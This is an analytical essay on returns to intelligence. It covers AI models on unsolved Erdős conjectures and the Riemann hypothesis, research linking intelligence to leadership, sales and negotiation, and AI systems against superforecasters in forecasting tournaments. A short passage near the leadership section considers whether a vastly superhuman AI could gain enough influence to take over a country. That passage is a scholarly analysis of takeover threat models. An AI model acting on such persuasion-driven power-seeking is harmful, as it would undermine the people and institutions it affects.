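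Kording and Marinescu take these trends as evidence that returns to intelligence saturate. But the trends concern the number of researchers, and adding researchers is different from making them abler. If each of n researchers independently has a probability q of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, a thousand working independently have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, a hundred researchers are enough for about the same odds. If the problem is beyond everyone, adding researchers doesn't help. In practice, extra researchers add less than this calculation implies, because people with the same training try the same ideas. A growing profession may also have to recruit less able people, which would reduce productivity per researcher even if ideas were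 no harder to find.

### AI models on unsolved problems

With AI models, researchers can vary ability while keeping the problem and the budget the same. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 unproved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

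Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more conjectures. The table covers all of Astra's attempts, including the main run.

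| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

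Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, so a model equally good at them would be very unlikely to have failed both. Without the repeated attempts, a score of 2 against 0 would be weak evidence. The older models could still have had some chance of solving these problems, since a model with an even chance on each would miss both a quarter of the time. But four such models would all miss both only about once in 250 runs, so at least some of the older models were well behind Astra.

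### What a threshold hides

Steady progress can look like a sudden leap when a proof with one missing step earns no credit. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, as in Kremer's model of production. If each step is right 80% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% when each step is right 90% of the time, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

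With many problems of differing difficulty, the steps average out into a smooth curve. Two successes in 68 mean that few of Bloom's problems were too hard for the older models but solvable by Astra at that budget. They are little evidence of how many were only slightly too hard for Astra. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since Astra had to translate each proof into Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's 18-page solution of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the solution used.

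Bloom's selection makes the problems harder than a typical set of important ones, because he could choose only from Erdős's problems that were still open after people had been trying AI on them for more than a year. Models do much better on problems that somebody has already solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems with known solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, a project that used problems whose solutions were known to their authors but unpublished. Four AI systems tried ten of these, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade from expert referees.

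Running more copies of Astra helped on problems at the edge of its ability but was nearly useless on the rest, much as the formula for researchers predicts. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so a second or third try was well worth paying for. But Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. The whole effort cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the main run, and yielded three more solutions.

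Google DeepMind had a similar experience with AlphaProof Nexus, a system built around its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler version, which only let the model write proofs and read Lean's error messages, could also prove all nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones. But Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine results as parts of seven problems, of which they consider four unambiguously solved.

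### Results since September

The open problems are being solved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, including Astra's five. This counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it does not mean that a model's score rose from 3% to 25%. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on October 6.

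That release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is a rough success rate because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish. There was no such figure for Astra's ten mathematical results in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems and failed, but it doesn't report how many.

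OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). The results with Lean proofs are much more reliable, provided that the Lean statement matches the original problem. A mathematician still has to check this and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

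A new model may also produce a new result because nobody had asked older models the same question. A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that both Sol and Fable could prove one of Astra's August results once somebody asked them to. If so, the older models had the ability but nobody had given them the problem, much like the talented children in Bell's study who never met an inventor. The comparison with Astra somewhat favors the older models, because knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to persist.

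The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts his method with OpenAI's October release, in which almost every result came from a simple prompt. Alpöge used his expertise to guide repeated attempts, although he said he could not keep up with Claude near the end. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without a run in which Claude worked alone or Alpöge worked with an older model.

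Independent checks support the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release and confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland reported that two independently written checkers accepted it (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein ran four checks of his own and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

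The proof also suggests that AI may avoid Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge. Quanta Magazine reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told colleagues that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". No human specialist knows all of that well, but a model can learn it in training, and every copy of the model then has the same knowledge.

The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. Its second version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

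## Intelligence in leaders, salespeople and negotiators

Leaders, salespeople and negotiators succeed only if other people follow them, buy from them or accept their terms. By contrast, a computer can confirm a mathematical proof that no person fully understands. A more intelligent leader, salesperson or negotiator could find better arguments, but could also be harder to understand or like.

### How closely intelligence and leadership go together

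Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correction for range restriction. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59% of the time. The corrected correlation is slightly weaker than the lower of the two estimates for job performance, 0.31.

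The correlation was higher when observers judged how intelligent a leader was than when the leader took a written test. One explanation is that people who lead well seem clever to those around them. Another is that seeming clever helps a person to become the leader in the first place. Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, tested the second idea on 347 business students, and their results fitted it quite well. Either way, the written tests are the better evidence on intelligence itself. Between test scores and other people's opinions of how effective a leader is, the correlation is only 0.17, as Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) note in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

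### The theory that influence peaks

A strong relation that rises and then falls could produce only a weak correlation. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed four versions of such a relation in 1985, which he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications.

In the first version, people accept a leader who is more intelligent than they are, so influence depends on the share of the group that the leader outscores. This share rises quickly near the average and then flattens, so more intelligence makes little difference beyond an IQ of about 120. The second version adds that people can't understand someone who is much more intelligent than they are. Simonton set the limit at about one standard deviation, which puts peak influence at an IQ of 108. The third version also subtracts the people who are more intelligent than the leader, since they can criticise the leader's ideas.

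If z is the leader's distance above the group average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that point, influence in the third version is

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but able to follow, and the second is the share of potential critics. The table's values are rounded.

| Leader's distance above average | Less intelligent | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Influence in the third version |
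|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 1 | 84% | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 1.2 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 2 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The peak is at 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Simonton used a standard deviation of 16 points, which makes this an IQ of 119. The fourth version applies the same rule to groups with different averages, so a group averaging 110 would prefer a leader with an IQ of about 129. The best gap between leader and group average ranges from 8 to 20 points, and is smaller in groups that care more about getting along than about getting a task done.

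The one-standard-deviation limit looks arbitrary, but the peak doesn't depend much on its exact size. If people could follow someone two standard deviations above them, the peak would move only to about 1.35. The more important assumption is that a limit exists. Antonakis and colleagues point out that if leaders could put their ideas in terms that everyone understood and accepted, the first version would apply and influence would never fall. Simonton assumes they can't, because simple language would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others.

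### Testing the peak on managers

Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton, tested the theory on middle managers, mostly from multinational companies. They had ratings of 379 managers but intelligence scores for only 171, who took a 12-minute test called the Wonderlic. About eight people, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and bosses, rated each manager on behaviour that people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others and setting a strategy. Office workers average an IQ of about 106 on the Wonderlic, so the theory predicted that ratings would peak about 18 points higher, at 124.

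The ratings peaked at about 120, close enough to 124 for chance to explain the difference. The curve appeared in eight of ten measures of good leadership and in ratings of how effective the manager was. Antonakis and colleagues also expected the reverse curve for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but did not find it.

The rise is much better established than the fall. The managers averaged 111, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 38 of the 171 were above 120 and about 10 were above 130. The researchers fitted a parabola, which cannot level off. If ratings really rose up to a score of 120 and then stayed flat, the best-fitting parabola could still turn downwards near the top. The article also gives two different figures, −0.37 and −0.61, for how steeply the ratings fall at the same high score. Leaving intelligence out of the model made its predictions for new managers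 about 11% less accurate. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence matters to the ratings, but it doesn't show whether they fall or level off at high scores.

The study also measured opinions, not results. A manager whom colleagues find hard to follow may still make the company more money, and Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence is useless in a leader. They expect a much higher peak for chief executives, or no peak at all, because their job involves more strategy. Brown, Wai and Chabris looked at many other outcomes in a far larger sample and found hardly any that fell at high ability.

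Political leaders show a similar contrast between popularity and performance. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports that experts' ratings of 39 American presidents correlate at 0.56 with a trait called Intellectual Brilliance, which other raters scored from descriptions of the presidents with the names removed. Yet Antonakis and colleagues report that the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins, and they quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's view that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

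Intellectual Brilliance is broader than g, however, because it includes wide interests, artistic taste and inventiveness. Simonton finds that it predicts performance better than estimated IQ does. The descriptions also came from biographers who knew how each presidency had turned out. Simonton's earlier research on 342 European monarchs shows how much this could matter. The monarchs' rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with their rated leadership, but at only 0.13 with the number of notable events in their reigns. Event counts are a crude measure of a ruler, but opinions of the ruler affect them less easily than they affect ratings.

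### Who reaches powerful positions

Another way to study influence is to look at people who have gained authority over others. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the Swedish military tests of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (with at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5%.

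The psychologist's interview score predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did, and height was the weakest of the three predictors. When Adams and colleagues combined all three, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%. But more than 100 times as many other managers scored higher on the combined measure and never ran a large company during those seven years.

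Men in the top 4% for cognitive ability made up 17% of the large-company chief executives, so they were about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. Most of the chief executives still came from outside that group, because it is small.

A modest correlation between intelligence and suitability, combined with strong competition for the job, is enough to produce this pattern. If companies picked the most suitable man in 1,000, and intelligence correlated with suitability at 0.3, the chosen men would have an average IQ of about 115, and about 22% of them would be in the top 4% for intelligence. Both figures are close to the Swedish ones, so the data can be explained without a peak, with every extra IQ point improving a man's chances. Among the chief executives themselves, pay and company size rose almost in a straight line with the three traits, though the traits explained little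 of the variation in either.

Swedish politicians are also more intelligent, on average, than the people they represent and have more leadership ability, according to an earlier draft of *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The study covered all of the country's municipal politicians and members of parliament. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for family background, and politicians came from all social classes in fairly even proportions. The researchers attribute this combination mainly to politicians from poorer families, who were well above the average for their background.

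These results count against a strong version of Simonton's theory, in which voters reject anyone noticeably cleverer than themselves. They fit a mild version well, since an IQ of 114 is not far below his predicted peak for a group of average ability. Studies of who holds office can't settle the matter, because boards and party members have already chosen the people in top jobs for many other qualities.

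### Selling

Sales should be a better test, since a salesperson's job is to persuade and the company records the results. In 1998 the psychologist Andrew Vinchur and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that more intelligent salespeople got clearly better ratings from their supervisors but sold hardly any more than the others.

Sales figures are noisy, because a mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a good one with a poor territory. But noise alone would not remove the relation between intelligence and sales. If skill accounted for only a fifth of the variance in sales and territory for the rest, a correlation of 0.4 between intelligence and skill would still produce a correlation of 0.18 between intelligence and sales. Vinchur and colleagues also found that salespeople with a stronger drive to achieve sold more, so the figures were good enough to reveal the effect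 of at least one trait.

Supervisors may have rated intelligent staff highly for work that sales figures leave out, such as writing accurate reports or helping colleagues. That work has real value but little to do with persuading customers. Or supervisors may just have been impressed by clever people, as the students in Rubin's study perhaps were. In research on leadership, by contrast, Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated equally well with opinions and with objective measures.

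A near-zero average can also hide opposite effects in different people. The marketing researcher Willem Verbeke and colleagues (2008) found that intelligence improved salespeople's performance if they were socially competent and worsened it if they were not. If half of a sales force gained from intelligence and the other half lost by the same amount, a study of the whole force would find no relation. Lindqvist and Vestman's wage data partly fit this pattern, since cognitive ability paid better for men who also had high interview scores.

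Verbeke's result fits Simonton's idea that clever people can lose their audience, but in Verbeke's account the cause is a lack of social skill. This explanation is more hopeful for clever salespeople, because they can learn to listen to customers. It also makes it less likely that intelligence starts to do harm at the same level for everyone, since that level would depend on a person's social skill.

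### Negotiating

A negotiator can do well by taking more from the other side or by finding a deal that is better for both. Suppose a supplier and a customer must agree on a price and a delivery date. The price is worth up to 8 points to the supplier and 2 to the customer, and the date is worth up to 2 to the supplier and 8 to the customer. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If the supplier gets its price and the customer gets its date, each gets 8. If the supplier wins on both issues, it gets 10 and the customer gets nothing.

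| Deal | Supplier's gain | Customer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each wins the issue it values more | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Supplier wins both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Only the last deal shows power over the other side. In the second, the supplier may have been clever enough to notice that the two sides cared about different things, but the customer benefited just as much.

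Sudeep Sharma, William Bottom and Hillary Anger Elfenbein (2013) combined the evidence on negotiators' personal traits and found that cognitive ability helped to predict how negotiations turned out. They examined individual gains, joint gains and each side's satisfaction. Most researchers had thought for many years that a negotiator's traits hardly affected the result.

The two kinds of gain should respond differently when everyone becomes more capable. If the supplier and the customer both hire better negotiators, neither can expect a larger share, but they are more likely to find the deal worth 16 points. A correlation between intelligence and individual gains therefore shows how much an advantage over the other side helps, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if both sides had equally good AI agents bargaining for them.

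### An agent far outside the human range

If an AI's intelligence were ten standard deviations above the human average, and the human correlations continued in a straight line, a correlation of 0.27 would make it 2.7 standard deviations better than average as a leader, or about as good as the best of 300 people. A correlation of 0.17 would make it about as good as the best of 20. Neither would be enough for it to take over a country by charm. In the third version of Simonton's theory, the same AI would have almost no influence, because nobody could understand it.

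Studies of people don't establish which of these answers is right. The correlations show that being somewhat more intelligent than other people gives a person only a little more influence over them. Experiments have also found that people differ only a little in how persuasive they are. These findings are evidence against the assumption that influence rises steeply with intelligence from the start, but they don't rule out a steep rise at higher levels of intelligence.

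Some limits on clever people may not apply to an AI. A manager addressing a mixed audience has to choose one level of explanation, and will bore some people or confuse others. An AI that talks to each person separately can choose a different level for each, and in that case Simonton's peak disappears. Developers can also train a model to be friendly and patient as well as clever, whereas a company has to find one person with all these qualities. If Verbeke and colleagues are right, the combination is worth more than cleverness or friendliness alone.

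Leaders can also borrow intelligence from others. A president has advisers and speechwriters, so a president's own IQ may be a poor guide to how much thought went into a speech or decision. A politician with ordinary intelligence and great personal appeal could use an AI in the same way without losing that appeal. Human studies would tend to miss the value of this help, because they record the test score of the person who gives the speech, not of whoever wrote it.

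## Forecasting tournaments with people and AI systems

Success at forecasting, unlike success at sales, doesn't depend on another person's cooperation. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions about future events, and the organizers score every answer once the outcomes are known. AI systems now enter these tournaments too, which makes them one of the few places where researchers can measure people and machines on the same scale.

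### The Brier score

Most tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can expect their lowest (best) score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 80% would average 0.22, and saying 90% would average 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

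Some researchers also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. The 70% forecast then scores 0.18 or 0.98. All scores below use the smaller scale.

### People who forecast well

The Good Judgment Project was a Pennsylvania-based university research team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the next three months. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 volunteers who had forecast up to 199 events over two years.

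The forecasters' average score was about 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for someone who gave every possible answer the same chance. Some were also consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. If the early scores had been due only to luck, the gap would have disappeared.

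The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with each thing that the researchers measured.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated a forecast | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence (visual pattern puzzles) | 0.23 |
| Intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
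| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy. It therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance in accuracy, as much as political knowledge does. This is an underestimate for the general population, because ability varied less among the volunteers, who all had degrees and did about as well as MIT students on a short reasoning test. If ability varied 1.5 times as much in the general population, the correlation for the combined tests would rise from 0.22 to about 0.32.

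The researchers randomly assigned people to teams and training, so those two results are the best evidence of cause and effect. If half of the volunteers worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 between teamwork and accuracy means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked alone. If accuracy rises linearly with intelligence, a person working alone would need to be almost three standard deviations more intelligent than the other volunteers to gain as much. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

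Updating has the highest correlation, partly because of how the tournament worked. Most questions stayed open for months, so anyone who returned to a question near its deadline knew more than someone who had answered once and left. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared while the effect of intelligence remained strong. The more intelligent volunteers also updated more often, so some of the apparent benefit of updating may come from intelligence.

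Ability predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on, with the correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy falling from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice reduces the advantage of more intelligent forecasters. The later questions could also have been less predictable, which would weaken every correlation, but the early leaders kept their lead, which counts against this explanation. Chang and colleagues found that ability and practice made largely separate contributions to accuracy.

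### Selecting good forecasters

The project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the average superforecaster has an IQ of 113, at about the 80th percentile. A modest correlation between accuracy and IQ would produce a similar average. If the correlation were 0.3 in the general population, the most accurate 2% would have an average IQ of about 111. Mellers (2015) concludes in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

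Finding accurate forecasters takes months, because their forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Cognitive tests are faster, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence was a consistent predictor among the traits measured beforehand. But past accuracy is a better predictor. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) ranks psychological traits fourth of five kinds of evidence, behind past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters and behaviour during the tournament, and ahead of credentials and knowledge of the subject.

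Tests designed for forecasting predict accuracy better than intelligence tests do. Petrov, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, shorten the testing by choosing each person's next task based on their performance so far. Another test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. That is far more than any intelligence test has explained, but this test includes some real forecasting questions. Its cognitive tasks measure skills such as using base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and revising a probability when new evidence arrives. These skills predict accuracy even among people with equal general intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, notes that the test is better at identifying the worst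 forecasters than at identifying the best.

### Ordinary people's forecasts

Tournament volunteers are unusual, and ability may matter more in the general population. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) used a survey that asked 3,946 English people over 50 how likely they were to reach a certain age, such as 75 or 85. He compared their answers with official life tables and adjusted for differences in health and habits. People who did better on cognitive tests gave answers closer to the tables and changed them less from one interview to the next.

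The University of Bath's press release *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that people in the bottom 2.5% for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those in the top 2.5%. ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* puts the errors at 26 and 12 percentage points, respectively. These figures imply that errors shrink by about 18% for each standard deviation of IQ, which matches Dawson's estimate from genes linked to IQ. His estimate from the test scores is about 10%, which would make the bottom group's errors about one and a half times as large as the top group's.

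The second estimate may be too low because of random error in the tests, or the first may be too high because the genes affect more than IQ. Neither estimate shows whether the predictions came true, because Dawson compared them with population averages, not with how long each person lived. In *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025), Dawson said he expected the result to hold for other kinds of forecast but had no evidence for this.

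Forecasts of inflation follow the same pattern. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* reports that in a large, representative group of men, those with higher IQs made steadily smaller errors. The improvement seems greatest among low scorers. Men in the lowest of nine groups by test score expected inflation of 3.5% on average, the middle group expected 2.4% and the top group 2.3%. Many of the lowest scorers did not understand what inflation was, and more ability may improve forecasts less once people understand the question.

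### How AI models score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main test that compares AI models with superforecasters. It has 1,000 questions, which a program writes and regularly replaces. Every question is about an event that has not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answer in training. In 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions, chosen at random, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

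Superforecasters were still ahead of the best models about a year later. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for them. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and looked likely to catch up in late 2026.

AI models' Brier scores have fallen by 0.016 a year while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 10-point gain in capability has roughly gone with a fall of 0.011 in the Brier score. Some of this fall may be due to newer models having read more recent news, rather than to better reasoning. The improvement also can't stay linear for long, because a model at 0.081 that kept improving by 0.016 a year would have a perfect score in about five years, which is impossible if chance affects any of the events.

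By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be a 41% chance of the superforecasters leading by at least as much as they did. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that chance was about 15%, so the superforecasters may well still be better than those systems.

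The result also depends on the type of question. A program generates half of the question types from databases of share prices, weather and similar data, where a computer can look up thousands of past cases. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, and more often require judgement about something new. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters were well ahead on market questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

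### Doubts about the comparison

Good Judgment has reasonable objections to this, though it also has an interest in disputing it because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so AI systems are now answering different questions, and the adjustment for difficulty has to correct for the difference. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, and with enough entries one will eventually rank above the superforecasters by luck. If each of 500 entries had a 1% chance of this, at least one would almost certainly do it.

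Another objection is that the comparison favors humans, because the human score comes from the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group with a group. This objection is now much weaker because the leading AI systems combine several models.

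Another problem is that forecasters can see the market price when they answer a market question, and copying it is a good strategy. *The copier line*, a forum post, calculates the score of a program that only copies the price. The post uses the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100% where an uninformed guess scores 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
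| Uninformed guess | 50.0 |
| Copying the market price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

A program with no forecasting ability could therefore achieve most of Cassi's lead over an uninformed guess by copying the market price. A high score on market questions partly reflects how well other people have already forecast the event. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did without that correction.

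### What the model itself contributes

Cassi's entry uses several language models. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles, discards the irrelevant ones, collects forecasts from several models and has another model assess their reasoning. Its score therefore depends on much more than the intelligence of any one model.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another such system, describes effective search as arguably the most important part of forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes a similar case. Its author works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks AI still has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by doing a week's research in half an hour.

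Averaging models' forecasts improves the Brier score, where lower is better, even if no model improves. Suppose one model gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.53, while the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Either way, the combined forecast beats the models' average score by 0.04, which is more than two years of progress at the rate measured on ForecastBench. Real models gain less from averaging because their forecasts differ less.

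Statistical corrections can also determine who wins. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). Its developers then used a standard method to correct its over- or underconfidence, which improved its score to 0.0934, but they did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way. Tests on past questions have another weakness, since a search may find articles written after the event. The review questions whether any AI system has been proven to match a superforecaster and recommends more tests on live questions.

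The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. With an improvement of 0.016 a year, that gap is about 0.008. If this is right, search, averaging and the other additions help, but most of the improvement since 2024 has come from better models.

### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

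Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events. It also tests AI models with one standard prompt, which removes most of the differences in how developers use them. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them in mid-2027.

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship.

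Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that expensive additions to the models improved accuracy little, although luck has a large effect on the result of a single tournament.

This result is weaker evidence that AI forecasts each question better than people do. The prize money for people was only $5,000, and the world's best forecasters may not have entered. Entrants earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the right answer, which favours a program that can answer every question on the first day and check the news every hour. If a person earned 10 points on each of 40 questions and a program earned 8 on each of 60, the program would win 480 to 400 despite scoring lower on every question both answered. Telling the Future compares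 such results to exhibition matches.

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A customer with a hundred questions might choose the cheaper forecasts even if they were slightly less accurate.

### The limit set by the events

Even a forecaster who knows that an event has exactly a 70% chance will score 0.21 on average, and no amount of intelligence can improve on this. For any event with probability p and forecast q, the average Brier score is

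p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the score comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error, so a better forecaster can reduce only the second. Being wrong by 10 percentage points loses a forecaster only 0.01, so good forecasters can have similar scores even when one understands events noticeably better.

Nobody knows p. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) approached this problem by having many researchers predict the same outcomes from the same data. In their Fragile Families Challenge, teams received thousands of facts about American children and their families from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

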